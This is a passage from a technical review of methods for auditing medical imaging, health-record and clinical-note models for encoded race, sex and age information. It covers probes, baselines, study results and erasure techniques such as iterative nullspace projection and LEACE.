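| Frozen, trained on disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Frozen, trained on disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to predict race | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

An encoder trained without X-rays predicted race about as well as the disease model did, so the disease model's score is not evidence that it learned to recognise race in order to detect disease. Glocker and colleagues compare the race-prediction test to a diagnostic test with "100% sensitivity but unknown specificity", because a head can use two numbers that together reveal race without using the information about race. For example, a head that detects disease from *x*₁ + *x*₂ does not use *x*₁ − *x*₂, even if that difference identifies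 race perfectly.

The third step was multitask training, which trains one encoder with separate heads to predict disease, race and sex. If information about race helped the model detect disease, training it to predict race should improve disease detection. Multitask training made almost no difference to disease detection. The AUROC for "no finding" on CheXpert was 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the model trained on disease alone, while the AUROC for race rose to between 0.95 and 0.96.

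Glocker and colleagues considered the objection that the disease model might already have picked up race by itself, and so had nothing to gain from multitask training. They replied that race should then be about as easy to recover from the disease model as from the multitask model, but the average AUROC was about 0.17 lower for the disease model. This gap shows that the disease model encodes race less strongly, but not that it ignores the race information it has.

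### Where race, sex and disease appeared

Glocker and colleagues computed principal components from all the CheXpert test images and plotted 1,000 images from each racial group. In the model trained only on disease, the first component separated patients with an effusion from patients with no finding. The same plots showed no obvious pattern when coloured by race or sex, but younger patients clustered near "no finding", as one would expect.

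In the multitask model, by contrast, sex dominated the first component, disease was clearest in the second, and race appeared mainly in the third and fourth. This model had received race and sex labels during training, so the order does not describe disease detectors in general.

Principal components are at right angles to one another whatever the data, so this property doesn't support Glocker and colleagues' suggestion that the features most useful for disease, sex and race may be largely unrelated. The disease head also isn't restricted to the second component. If it gives some weight to the third, its predictions depend on a component in which race appeared.

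The separation was also less clear than the plots suggested. The multitask model's first component differed significantly between all three pairs of racial groups and between patients with an effusion and those with no finding, so it was related to both race and disease. No pair of racial groups differed significantly on the second component.

### Judging reliance from output scores

The components describe the inputs to the head. Glocker and colleagues also plotted its outputs, the scores for "no finding" and effusion before the model converts them into probabilities. They again saw no obvious pattern by race or sex, and in the caption for the multitask model they conclude that these characteristics seem "not relevant for the disease detection in this application".

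Their own tests were less reassuring. These are the *p*-values for differences between racial groups in the output scores, corrected for the number of tests:

| Model and output | White/Asian | Asian/Black | Black/White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease only, "no finding" | 0.031 | 0.00098 | 1.00 |
| Disease only, effusion | 1.00 | below 0.0001 | 0.00025 |
| Multitask, "no finding" | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 0.70 |
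| Multitask, effusion | 0.75 | 0.00017 | 0.018 |

Eight of the twelve comparisons are statistically significant, but the study gives no effect sizes, so the differences could be too small to matter. Resampling with replacement can also put copies of the same image into the test set, which makes *p*-values too small. Still, the effusion scores of Black patients were visibly shifted in the plots, which matches the lower detection rate.

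The plots and tests cannot show whether the model relies on race, because its outputs can differ between groups for other reasons. Resampling equalised how many patients in each group had an effusion, but not how large the effusions were. If one group's effusions are smaller on average, its scores will be lower even if the head does not use race.

Predictions can also rely on race even when the groups' scores have similar distributions. Suppose effusions look fainter in one group because its images come from older machines, which lowers the head's sum *z* by 0.5, and the head adds 0.5 whenever the representation indicates that group. The two effects cancel, so the groups' scores look alike, although every prediction for that group depends on information about race.

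Glocker and colleagues concluded that they "could not find strong evidence" that the models used race directly or indirectly. However, their statistical tests suggested some association between patient characteristics and predictions, and they warned that visual inspection can miss weak associations. They also cautioned that no inspection tool can replace a well-designed validation study.

### A foundation model with larger differences

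Glocker's group then examined a foundation model, a large pretrained model that developers adapt to many tasks. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* compares this model, which was frozen and available only through a programming interface, with the DenseNet from the earlier study. The group again used the 127,118 CheXpert radiographs from 42,884 patients. They extracted features for the 38,240 test images and resampled them as before.

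The researchers compared three pairs of racial groups, and men with women, on each of the first three components, which captured most of the difference between diseased and healthy patients. Of these twelve comparisons, ten were significant for the foundation model (seven of nine for race and all three for sex) and four for the DenseNet (all for race). The result held when the researchers used only one image per patient, so repeated images do not explain it. The study again reports *p*-values without effect sizes.

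The foundation model's representation was also less concentrated on a few components, with the first four accounting for 37% of its variation, compared with 53% in the DenseNet. (The article's text gives these as totals for the first three components, but the individual percentages add up to them only if the fourth is included.) The researchers inferred that the foundation model captures more information that may be unrelated to disease.

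The group trained three heads of increasing complexity on the frozen features and scored each with Youden's *J*, the share of sick patients a model catches minus the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags. In relative terms, *J* for "no finding" was 6.8% to 7.8% below the model's average over all subgroups for female patients, and *J* for effusion was 10.7% to 11.6% below average for Black patients. With the linear head, *J* for effusion was 0.44 in Black patients and averaged about 0.50. That head detected 62% of effusions in Black patients and 73% in White patients.

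| Finding and model | White | Asian | Black | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, foundation model | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Effusion, DenseNet | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| "No finding", foundation model | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| "No finding", DenseNet | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Collapsed lung, foundation model | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
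| Collapsed lung, DenseNet | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The article concludes that bias in the features "led to" the performance disparities. Apart from the fact that the two occurred together, the evidence for this is mainly a plausible mechanism. The article argues that if frozen features separate patients by race or sex, a head is likely to learn different rules for different groups, and further training can't correct the features because the encoder is inaccessible. It also notes that over 700,000 of the model's training images came from India, which may have contributed to the racial differences.

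The group did not remove the racial differences from the features and measure the errors again. The comparison involves only two models, which differ in much more than how strongly they encode race. The DenseNet's layers were all trained on CheXpert images, while the foundation model stayed frozen, and the article acknowledges that this may explain part of the gap. The DenseNet already had a gap, with a *J* for effusion in Black patients about 5% below its own average. The foundation model did worse overall, which could by itself have widened that gap.

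Strong encoding of race or sex doesn't predict which group will have more errors, or for which disease. The heads received the same features, with the same information about race, yet for collapsed lung (pneumothorax) Black patients had the highest *J* of the three racial groups. Men and women differed significantly on every component tested, but for effusions women did slightly better than men. Encoding may still contribute to some of the gaps.

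RSNA's press summary, *AI Chest X-Ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias*, repeats the causal wording but also quotes Glocker describing feature inspection as a way to flag issues that need a second look. The evidence supports that use well.

### Running many detectors on the same representations

Each test can miss something, so it seems sensible to run many and count how many agree. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package that does this with more than 20 detectors. The paper evaluates 13 that need only the representations and labels, including a probe, a clustering method, tests on each number in the representation, and measures of subgroup gaps in predictions.

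Cajas and colleagues first tested the detectors on artificial representations made of pure noise, with no difference between the groups. Three detectors gave a positive result every time, whether each patient was represented by 128, 256 or 512 numbers. One tests for a direction that separates the groups, one for a small subset of the numbers that is enough to tell them apart, and one for different rates of positive predictions. The first probably fails because, in hundreds of dimensions, some direction will separate any two finite groups by chance. A positive result from a detector that always gives one is uninformative, so Cajas and colleagues recommend counting only the other ten.

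They then tested seven encoders on 2,000 CheXpert images and four on roughly 1,300 MIMIC images with race labels. A fourth detector, based on frequencies, also flagged noise every time at 512 dimensions, the largest size tested, but it remains in their adjusted count. Removing it as well lowers most of the totals further:

| Data and encoders | Detectors flagging race | Without the three | Also without frequency |
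|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, five general encoders | 7 of 13 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 9 |
| CheXpert, two medical encoders | 6 of 13 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 9 |
| MIMIC, RAD-DINO and two general encoders | 5 of 13 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
| MIMIC, MedSigLIP | 5 of 13 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 9 |

Of the detectors remaining in the last column, only the clustering method tests the representation itself for race. The others measure differences in error rates between groups or combinations of groups.

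Cajas and colleagues also found that a rule requiring at least seven of twelve detectors to agree produced no false alarms on noise. The twelve exclude the detector for combinations of groups, which needs two attributes. At most six of the twelve detectors flagged race on the CheXpert images and at most five on the MIMIC images, so the rule would not have flagged race for any encoder.

The encoders may still have contained information about race. The probe flagged race for none of them, but it gives a yes-or-no answer based on a threshold, and a classifier can do better than chance without reaching it. Askari and Golnari recovered race from RAD-DINO, one of the encoders tested here. Cajas and colleagues suggest that race is encoded less linearly than sex, but a strict threshold and a small sample could explain the same result. The thresholds also hide differences between attributes. Within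 every encoder, exactly the same detectors flagged age and race, which Cajas and colleagues attribute to the yes-or-no scoring.

To check whether disease explained the results, they repeated the analysis among patients with the same diagnosis, using three of the encoders. On CheXpert, an average of 6.3 of 13 detectors flagged race, the same as for these encoders among all patients. After the adjustment, the average among patients with the same diagnosis was 3.3 of 10. The evidence for MIMIC is unclear because the race results are marked as unreliable in one table, where the smaller group had fewer than 20 patients, but in another table four to six detectors flagged race within individual diagnoses.

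Cajas and colleagues conclude that disease does not fully explain why race is detectable. The CheXpert result is consistent with this, but the number of significant test results can stay the same while the underlying difference shrinks considerably. Patients who share a diagnosis may also differ in age, severity of illness or the scanner used.

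## Training a classifier to recover race from the representation

A probe uses all the numbers in a representation at once, so it can find racial differences that are too small to see on a map or on any single component. Training a probe is easier than interpreting its score, which can be high for reasons that have little to do with the encoder.

### Fitting the probe

The auditor first runs every image, record or note through the encoder with its weights frozen and stores the output. If the weights could adapt to the race labels, the classifier's score would no longer apply to the encoder in clinical use.

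Next, the auditor divides the patients, not the images, into training, validation and test sets. Kim and colleagues put 70% of their patients in the training set and 15% in each of the others. Patients had an average of 3.8 X-rays each. If 70% of the images had been assigned to training at random instead, a test image from a patient with four X-rays would have had a 97% chance of having at least one other image from that patient in the training set. A classifier could then score well by recognising individual patients.

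The auditor then standardises each number in the representation by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training patients only. Without this step, the penalty in the next formula would fall more heavily on numbers with a small scale.

The usual probe is a logistic regression, which has the same form as a linear prediction head, except that *p* is now the probability that the patient's recorded race is Black. Training chooses the weights that minimise

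−(1/*n*) Σ [*r*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *r*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)] + λ Σ *w*ⱼ²

where *r*ᵢ is 1 for patients recorded as Black and 0 for patients recorded as White. The first part penalises confident mistakes. A Black patient with a *p* of 0.9 contributes 0.11 to the sum, and one with a *p* of 0.2 contributes 1.61. The second part, called L2 regularisation, penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents of the training set.

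The auditor sets the strength of the penalty, λ, by trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on validation data. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026), a study of disease detection, uses a typical procedure, trying four strengths, each ten times the last, and comparing them by five-fold cross-validation. This trains the classifier on four fifths of the training set, scores it on the remaining fifth, and repeats until each fifth has been used for scoring. The study also weights the classes so that both count equally in total. The auditor should use the test set only once, after making all these choices.

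To compute a 95% confidence interval for the test score, the auditor draws test patients at random with replacement, includes all images of each drawn patient, recomputes the score, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The interval spans the middle 95% of the recomputed scores. Drawing images instead of patients would usually make the interval too narrow.

This interval reflects variation in which patients are used for testing but not in which are used for training, which can matter just as much in a small dataset. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) probed brain-MRI models for the sex, age and autism diagnosis of 546 people, and compared two pretrained models with an untrained one. On a single split of the data, a pretrained model outscored the untrained one by at least 0.05 in five of 30 comparisons. Over 50 random splits, only one such lead remained. The largest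 lead on the single split, 0.157 for diagnosis (0.241 against 0.084), shrank to 0.023.

### Why 85% accuracy can mean nothing

Suppose that 850 of 1,000 test patients are White and 150 are Black. A probe that ignores the representation and labels every patient White is 85% accurate. A second probe uses the representation and correctly identifies 80% of each group, or 680 White and 120 Black patients. Its overall accuracy is lower, at 80%, even though it recovers information about race from the representation and the first probe does not.

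Balanced accuracy avoids the problem by averaging the share of correct answers in each group. The first probe gets (1.00 + 0) / 2, or 0.50, and the second gets 0.80. AUROC avoids it too, because a probe that gives everyone the same score has an AUROC of 0.50 whatever the group sizes. With *K* groups, guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 1/*K*, so results with different numbers of groups need rescaling before they can be compared. Rahbar uses (balanced accuracy − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. On this scale, a balanced accuracy of 0.80 becomes 0.60 with two groups and 0.75 with five.

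AUROC alone does not show how many patients in each group a probe classifies correctly. Zheng, Jacobs and Parekh (2024), in *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings*, probed representations of 3D CT scans from the National Lung Screening Trial. Their softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two groups, reached an AUROC of 0.998 for sex and 0.878 for race.

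The representations clearly contain information about race, but even with an AUROC that high, the probe may correctly classify few patients in a small group. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks patients. To be classified as Black, a patient must also score higher for Black than for White, which can be rare when nearly all the training patients are White. A different cut-off would then identify many more of the Black patients but would also misclassify more White ones. An auditor should therefore report balanced accuracy alongside AUROC.

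### Linear, nearest-neighbour and multilayer probes

A linear probe shows whether some weighted sum of the numbers in the representation separates the racial groups. This is the most relevant result for a model with a linear prediction head, because the head is also limited to weighted sums. However, the probe cannot show that the head uses the weighted sum that separates the groups.

A nearest-neighbour probe predicts each patient's race by a vote among the training patients with the most similar representations. A high score means that patients of the same race lie close together in the representation, but a low score is only weak evidence that race is not encoded, as the results of Sourget and colleagues showed.

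A multilayer probe, or multilayer perceptron, computes several hundred weighted sums, sets the negative ones to zero, and combines the results in a further weighted sum. It can therefore detect patterns that no single weighted sum can. For example, if two numbers in the representation have the same sign in Black patients and opposite signs in White patients, and all four combinations of signs are equally common, neither number predicts race by itself, nor does any weighted sum of the two. A linear probe would score about 0.5 on this pattern, and a multilayer probe would score close to 1.

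A multilayer probe does not seem to recover race from chest X-ray representations much better than a linear probe does. Askari and Golnari trained both kinds of probe on the same CheXpert patients. For race, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.802 and the multilayer probe 0.804 with RAD-DINO, and 0.704 and 0.683 with BiomedCLIP. The multilayer probe can do worse, as it did with BiomedCLIP, because it has more weights to fit with the same data. For age, however, it raised the AUROC with BiomedCLIP from 0.746 to 0.820.

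### Whether a strong probe finds information or learns the task

If a large multilayer probe recovers race, a sceptic can object that the probe may have learned to infer race from raw detail that the encoder only passed along. Researchers who study language models have argued about this objection since 2019.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested it on ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from 45 categories. For comparison they built a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary received a random category and kept it wherever it occurred. No rule of grammar connects the words to these categories, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control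 task:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear one on the grammar task, but far more accurate on the memorisation task. Its high grammar accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer restored some selectivity (the gap between accuracy on the two tasks) with almost no loss of grammar accuracy, and a well-chosen penalty on the weights also helped. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise probes at the time, did not reliably help.

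Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between finding information and learning the task. They argued that a probe should estimate the mutual information between the label and the representation, which is how much knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the label. For race *r* and representation *x*,

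*I*(*r*; *x*) = *H*(*r*) − *H*(*r*|*x*) ≥ *H*(*r*) − *L*

where *H* is entropy and *L* is the probe's average log loss on new patients, in bits. In the population that is 85% White, *H*(*r*) is 0.61 bits. A probe with a loss of 0.48 bits shows that the representation contains at least 0.13 bits about race. If a larger probe gets the loss down to 0.45, there must be at least 0.16 bits. A better probe always gives a tighter bound, so on this view the auditor should use the best one available, however complex.

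Pimentel and colleagues point out an awkward consequence of the same argument. Processing data can lose information but never add any, and a model that gives every sentence a different representation loses none. By the same reasoning, an encoder that gives every X-ray a different representation keeps all the information about race that was in the images, even if no practical probe could extract it. Such encoders differ only in how easy the information is to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues wrote that ease of extraction still needed a formal definition.

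*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed a measure that counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits needed to convey the probe. A probe that needs a more complicated rule to reach the same accuracy gets a worse score.

Critics have also questioned the assumption behind control tasks, that a representation cannot help a probe predict random labels. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe reached 74.5% accuracy on a random control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although an earlier test in the same study had suggested the opposite. A word's representation usually reveals which word it stands for, so it can help a probe look up the random label assigned to that word.

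Much of this dispute does not arise in an audit where no patient appears in both the training and test sets. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can do better than chance on their control task only for test words that also occur in the training set. Similarly, if each patient is given a random label, a probe of any size can memorise the labels of training patients but cannot predict those of test patients better than chance.

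The objection is still partly right, because a strong probe may extract information that the model's own head could not. The choice of probe should therefore depend on the purpose of the audit. An auditor who wants to know what a linear head could use needs a linear probe. If the concern is that someone with access to stored representations could infer patients' race, the auditor should use the strongest probe available, as Pimentel and colleagues argue.

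### Baselines and the questions they answer

Whichever side they take, researchers now broadly agree that a probe's accuracy means something only in comparison with a stated control, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes in its review of the dispute. Different controls answer different questions:

| Baseline | Question |
|---|---|
| Always guess the largest group | Is the score better than group sizes alone would give? |
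| Shuffled race labels | Does an error in the procedure inflate the score? |
| Same encoder with random weights | Did training make race easier to recover? |
| General-purpose image encoder | Did medical training make race easier to recover? |
| Raw input | Is race already easy to recover without an encoder? |

For the shuffled-label baseline, the auditor randomly reassigns the race labels among patients and repeats the entire procedure. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) trains a shuffled-label probe at every layer of the model, with the same data splits and settings as the probe trained on the true labels. It puts each speaker in only one split, as an audit should do with each patient.

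The average AUROC with shuffled labels should be close to 0.5. A clearly higher value usually means that some patients are in both the training and the test set. This check detects the overlap only if all images of a patient get the same shuffled label. If the auditor shuffles the labels image by image, recognising a patient no longer helps the probe predict the label, and the AUROC stays close to 0.5 despite the leak.

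Rahbar's main experiment shows why a probe's score should be compared with scores from random weights and raw input. The probes predicted where each brain scan was taken, not race. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.948 using the last layer of a model pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans. Probes scored 0.956 on the same model with random weights, and 0.95 on the raw image shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points. The site was already obvious in the scans and the encoders failed to remove it, so the pretrained model's high score is not evidence that it learned to recognise scanners. If training had added the information, a developer might be able to fix the problem with different training data, but in this case someone has to remove the information deliberately.

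The result for race in chest X-rays is less extreme. In the experiment by Glocker and colleagues, the encoder with random weights scored 0.67 for Black patients and the disease model scored 0.78, so training made race easier to recover. Random layers can also lose information. When Rahbar passed measurements of brain connectivity through five of them, the score for site fell from 0.81 to 0.36 and nearly all the information about age disappeared. An auditor therefore has to run this baseline on the model in question rather than rely on the result from another study.

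General-purpose encoders often encode race about as strongly as medical ones. In Askari and Golnari's audit, DINOv2, a model trained on ordinary images, scored 0.76, between the two medical encoders at 0.68 and 0.78. The 0.78 was for RAD-DINO, whose training data included CheXpert, the dataset used for the test. Kim and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish Black from White patients in MIMIC using representations from six encoders, four of them trained on natural images. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a mean of 0.83. An encoder can evidently pick up whatever separates these groups without being trained on X-rays.

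### Results for health records, X-rays and clinical notes

Intensive-care records contain measurements over time but no images of the patient. Liao, Voldman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and diSentangling patient static information from time-series Electronic hEalth Records (STEER)*, trained nine models on 108 variables from MIMIC-IV, including laboratory results, vital signs and treatments. Some models predicted death in hospital, and others predicted SOFA, a score of organ failure from 0 to 24. None received the patient's race, sex or age as input.

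Liao and colleagues then trained a two-layer probe on the output of each model's hidden layers. For race, they compared only Black and White patients, because the other groups were small. For age, they compared patients under 67 with the rest. They also tested the models and probes, without retraining, on eICU, a collection of intensive-care records from other American hospitals.

| Input to the probe | Race | Sex | Age |
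|---|---|---|---|
| Raw time series | 0.833 | 0.857 | 0.876 |
| Best model (predicts death) | 0.810 | 0.851 | 0.869 |
| All nine models | 0.767–0.810 | 0.823–0.851 | 0.845–0.869 |
| All nine models, on eICU | 0.709–0.767 | 0.654–0.729 | 0.722–0.786 |

The raw data gave the highest score in each column, so the information about race was already in the data, and the models lost a little of it. The results on eICU show that the probes had picked up more than a peculiarity of one Boston hospital, although some of the signal did not transfer. The probes recovered some illnesses better than race, with an AUROC of 0.941 for severe liver disease in the best model.

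In another experiment, Liao and colleagues gave one of the SOFA models 18 patient characteristics directly, including race, and its error stayed at about 1.69 points. They took this as further evidence that the time series already encoded the characteristics. This result is harder to interpret, because the error would also have stayed the same if the characteristics didn't help predict organ failure.

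STEER splits the representation into a sensitive part, meant to hold the information about race, and a remainder for clinical predictions. In the best version for race, the sensitive part predicted race with an AUROC of 0.755, and the error in predicting SOFA from the remainder rose from 1.69 to 1.76. So much of the information about race went into the sensitive part, and the remainder was still useful. An auditor would have to train a probe on the remainder to find out how much information about race also stayed there.

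In chest X-ray representations, information about race and sex is spread too widely to remove by deleting individual numbers. In *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings*, Santos, Marzullo and colleagues (2025) trained multilayer probes on representations from BiomedCLIP and from CXR Foundation, which produces 1,376 numbers per image, using ten-fold cross-validation split by patient. They ranked the numbers by how strongly each one affected the probe's output, deleted the top 10%, 20% or 50%, and trained new probes on the rest.

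Deleting half of the numbers in the representations lowered the AUROC for sex by less than 0.01, and the changes for age, ethnicity and insurance were negligible. The numbers probably duplicate much of one another's information, because the loss would be larger if the information were only spread across them. In the earlier example of 768 independent numbers that each differ slightly between two groups, deleting half would lower the best possible AUROC from 0.975 to 0.917. For ethnicity, the poster reports only the change and not the AUROC before deletion, so it is unclear how much information there was to lose.

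Disease predictions also stayed stable, but since the demographic information was still there, this says nothing about whether they depended on it.

For clinical notes, the result depends on which of the model's lists of numbers the auditor probes. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied the lists that the language model Llama-3.1-8B computes before summarising hospital stays from MIMIC-IV. The model computes one list for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. A hospital might store the last token's list, or the average over all tokens, to search or monitor its notes later. The probes used 20,000 examples for training and 2,500 for testing, divided equally among five groups, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

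| Representation | Linear probe, before | Linear probe, after |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | about 23% | 20.3% |
| Average over all tokens | about 32% | about 32% |

The second column shows the result after Liu and colleagues retrained part of the model to make race harder to recover from the last token. They succeeded for that token, with an interval of 18.8% to 21.9%, but race was still as recoverable as before from the average over all tokens. An auditor who probed only the last token would have concluded that the race information was gone. A hospital should therefore have the auditor probe the exact representation it stores or passes to its prediction head.

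The multilayer probe did not always score higher than the linear probe. On one version of the averaged representation, it scored 27.0% after the retraining, while the linear probe scored 32.2%. An auditor who used only the multilayer probe would have thought the retraining was partly successful there too.

Even 32% is a modest score, equal to 0.15 on a scale where guessing is 0 and perfection is 1. In one comparison, predicting race from the text itself worked no better. Liu and colleagues trained a separate language model to predict race from summaries written by the hospital's own staff, and it was right 29.8% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.62.

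### Reading a probe report

Suppose an auditor examines an encoder that a developer trained to detect disease in chest X-rays. The data cover 10,000 patients, 85% White and 15% Black. The test set has 1,500 patients, 225 of them Black. The auditor averages the representations of each patient's images.

| Line | Input and probe | AUROC (95% interval) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, always guess White | 0.50 | 0.50 |
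| 2 | Encoder, shuffled labels | 0.50 (0.46–0.54) | 0.50 |
| 3 | Encoder, linear | 0.79 (0.75–0.83) | 0.72 |
| 4 | Encoder, nearest neighbours | 0.60 (0.56–0.64) | 0.57 |
| 5 | Encoder, multilayer | 0.80 (0.76–0.84) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Encoder with random weights, linear | 0.69 (0.65–0.73) | 0.64 |
| 7 | General-purpose encoder, linear | 0.77 (0.73–0.81) | 0.70 |
| 8 | Image shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels, linear | 0.66 (0.62–0.70) | 0.61 |

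Line 1 is right for 85% of patients but contains no information. Its only use is to show that a plain accuracy of 85% elsewhere is unimpressive.

Line 2 is the first to check. Its value of 0.50 gives no sign that patients have leaked between the sets. If it were 0.60, the auditor would have to find the error and rerun everything.

Line 3 is the main result. A randomly chosen Black patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen White patient 79% of the time, and the interval is far from 0.50, so the representation encodes race. With a cut-off that gives the same error rate in both groups, the probe classifies 72% of patients correctly. Line 1 has an accuracy 13 percentage points higher but, unlike line 3, provides no evidence that the representation encodes race.

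Line 4 shows that patients of the same race are only slightly closer together than expected by chance, so a t-SNE map of this encoder's representations might well show the races thoroughly mixed. Line 5 is nearly the same as line 3, so a more flexible probe did no better with this amount of data. A larger probe trained on more patients might still recover race more accurately.

The untrained encoder in line 6 reaches 0.69. Training raised this to 0.79, but the gain may not depend on training on X-rays, because the general-purpose encoder in line 7 reaches 0.77. The intervals for lines 3 and 7 overlap, but this does not establish whether the two scores differ. Since both probes scored the same patients, the auditor should compute the difference in each resample. If the interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.05, the data would be compatible with no difference.

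Line 8 uses only 256 brightness values and still does better than chance, so some of the signal lies in the coarse pattern of light and dark. That pattern could reflect body shape, the patient's position or the machine's settings, and a probe trained only on race labels cannot distinguish between them.

A linear classifier recovers recorded race from this encoder's output with an AUROC of 0.79, and it does about as well on the output of a general-purpose encoder. The table does not show that the model learned to recognise race in order to detect disease.

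## Testing whether predictions change when race information is removed

To find out whether the prediction head uses race, an auditor has to change the race information and see whether the predictions change. A probe's score cannot show this because it doesn't depend on the head.

### Two heads on one representation

Take again a representation with only two numbers per patient. The first, *d*, rises with the visible signs of a disease. The second, *r*, is +1 in one racial group and −1 in the other. Head A gives these numbers weights of 1 and 0, and head B gives them weights of 1 and 0.5. For patients with the same signs of disease, *d* = 0.5, the predicted probabilities are:

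| Head | *r* = −1 | *r* = +1 | *r* set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: *z* = *d* | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| B: *z* = *d* + 0.5*r* | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

If doctors treat everyone above 0.6, both patients get treatment under head A, but only one does under head B.

The t-SNE map, the same-race neighbour share, the tests on components and the probe give the same results for both heads, because they all start from the same two numbers per patient. The probe, for example, has an AUROC of 1.0 for both. A better map or a stronger probe would not distinguish the heads, because they differ only in their weights. The last column does distinguish them, because setting *r* to 0 changes head B's predictions but not head A's.

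Encoding does set an upper limit on reliance. If no classifier of any kind can recover race from a representation *x*, no prediction *ŷ* that a head computes from it can depend on race statistically. This follows from the data-processing inequality,

*I*(*ŷ*; *r*) ≤ *I*(*x*; *r*)

where *I* is mutual information. Similarly, if the best possible classifier recovers race from a representation with an AUROC of 0.55, no prediction computed from that representation can rank patients by race any better than that. A limit of 1.0, however, fits head A as well as head B. A probe that fails is also weaker evidence than the inequality requires, because it rules out only the classifiers that the auditor tried.

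### Three ways to erase race

Race information in a real representation is spread across many numbers, so the auditor cannot remove it by setting one of them to 0. The usual methods find weighted sums of the numbers, called directions, that differ between the groups. In the formulas below, *g* is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, *ḡ* is the average of *g*, and *δ* is the average representation of the first group minus that of the second.

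Residualization predicts each number from recorded race by linear regression and keeps only what the regression leaves unexplained:

*x̃* = *x* − (*g* − *ḡ*)*δ*

Both groups then have the same average representation. *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues, 2023) used a matrix version that removes age, sex and race together. The method requires every new patient's recorded race, because what it subtracts depends on the patient's race.

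Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced, starts with a linear probe for race. If the probe has weights *w*, the method removes everything the probe could see:

*x̃* = *x* − *w*(*w*·*x*)/(*w*·*w*)

For example, with *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *x* = (2, 1), the probe's weighted sum is 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from *x* leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose weighted sum is 0. That probe can no longer predict race, but another may still be able to, using a different direction. The auditor therefore trains a new probe on the changed representations, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the largest group.

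*LEACE* (2023) replaced this loop with a single formula. It proved that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all groups have the same average representation, and then derived the smallest change that makes the averages equal. For two groups, the formula comes to

*x̃* = *x* − *s*(*x*)*δ*,  *s*(*x*) = *δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − *μ*) / (*δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*δ*)

where *μ* is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. The score *s*(*x*) is an estimate of race from the representation and averages exactly one unit higher in the first group. LEACE subtracts the group difference in proportion to this estimate, where residualization uses the recorded label, so it needs race only for the patients on whom the auditor fits it.

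All of these methods can remove medical information along with race. Suppose the groups in the two-number example are equally large and *d* averages 0.4 higher in the group with *r* = +1, because more of its members are ill. Residualization and LEACE both turn (*d*, *r*) into (*d* − 0.2*r*, 0), which removes a real difference in disease between the groups. Iterative projection may remove even more. If its first probe puts all its weight on *r*, *d* alone still predicts race slightly better than chance, so a second round removes *d* too, leaving nothing to predict the disease from. Real probes don't separate the two this cleanly even in the first round. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that probes put some weight on other features even in a setup designed to favour learning only the intended one.

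The methods also leave information behind. In this literature, "erased" usually means that linear classifiers can no longer detect the information. Ravfogel's team applied 35 rounds of projection to word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) to remove the difference between words associated with men and with women. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

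### The original head and a retrained head

After erasing race information from the representations, the auditor can feed the edited representations to the original prediction head or train a new head on them. The original head's predictions show whether that head uses the information. Training a new head shows whether the information is needed for prediction, given everything else in the representation.

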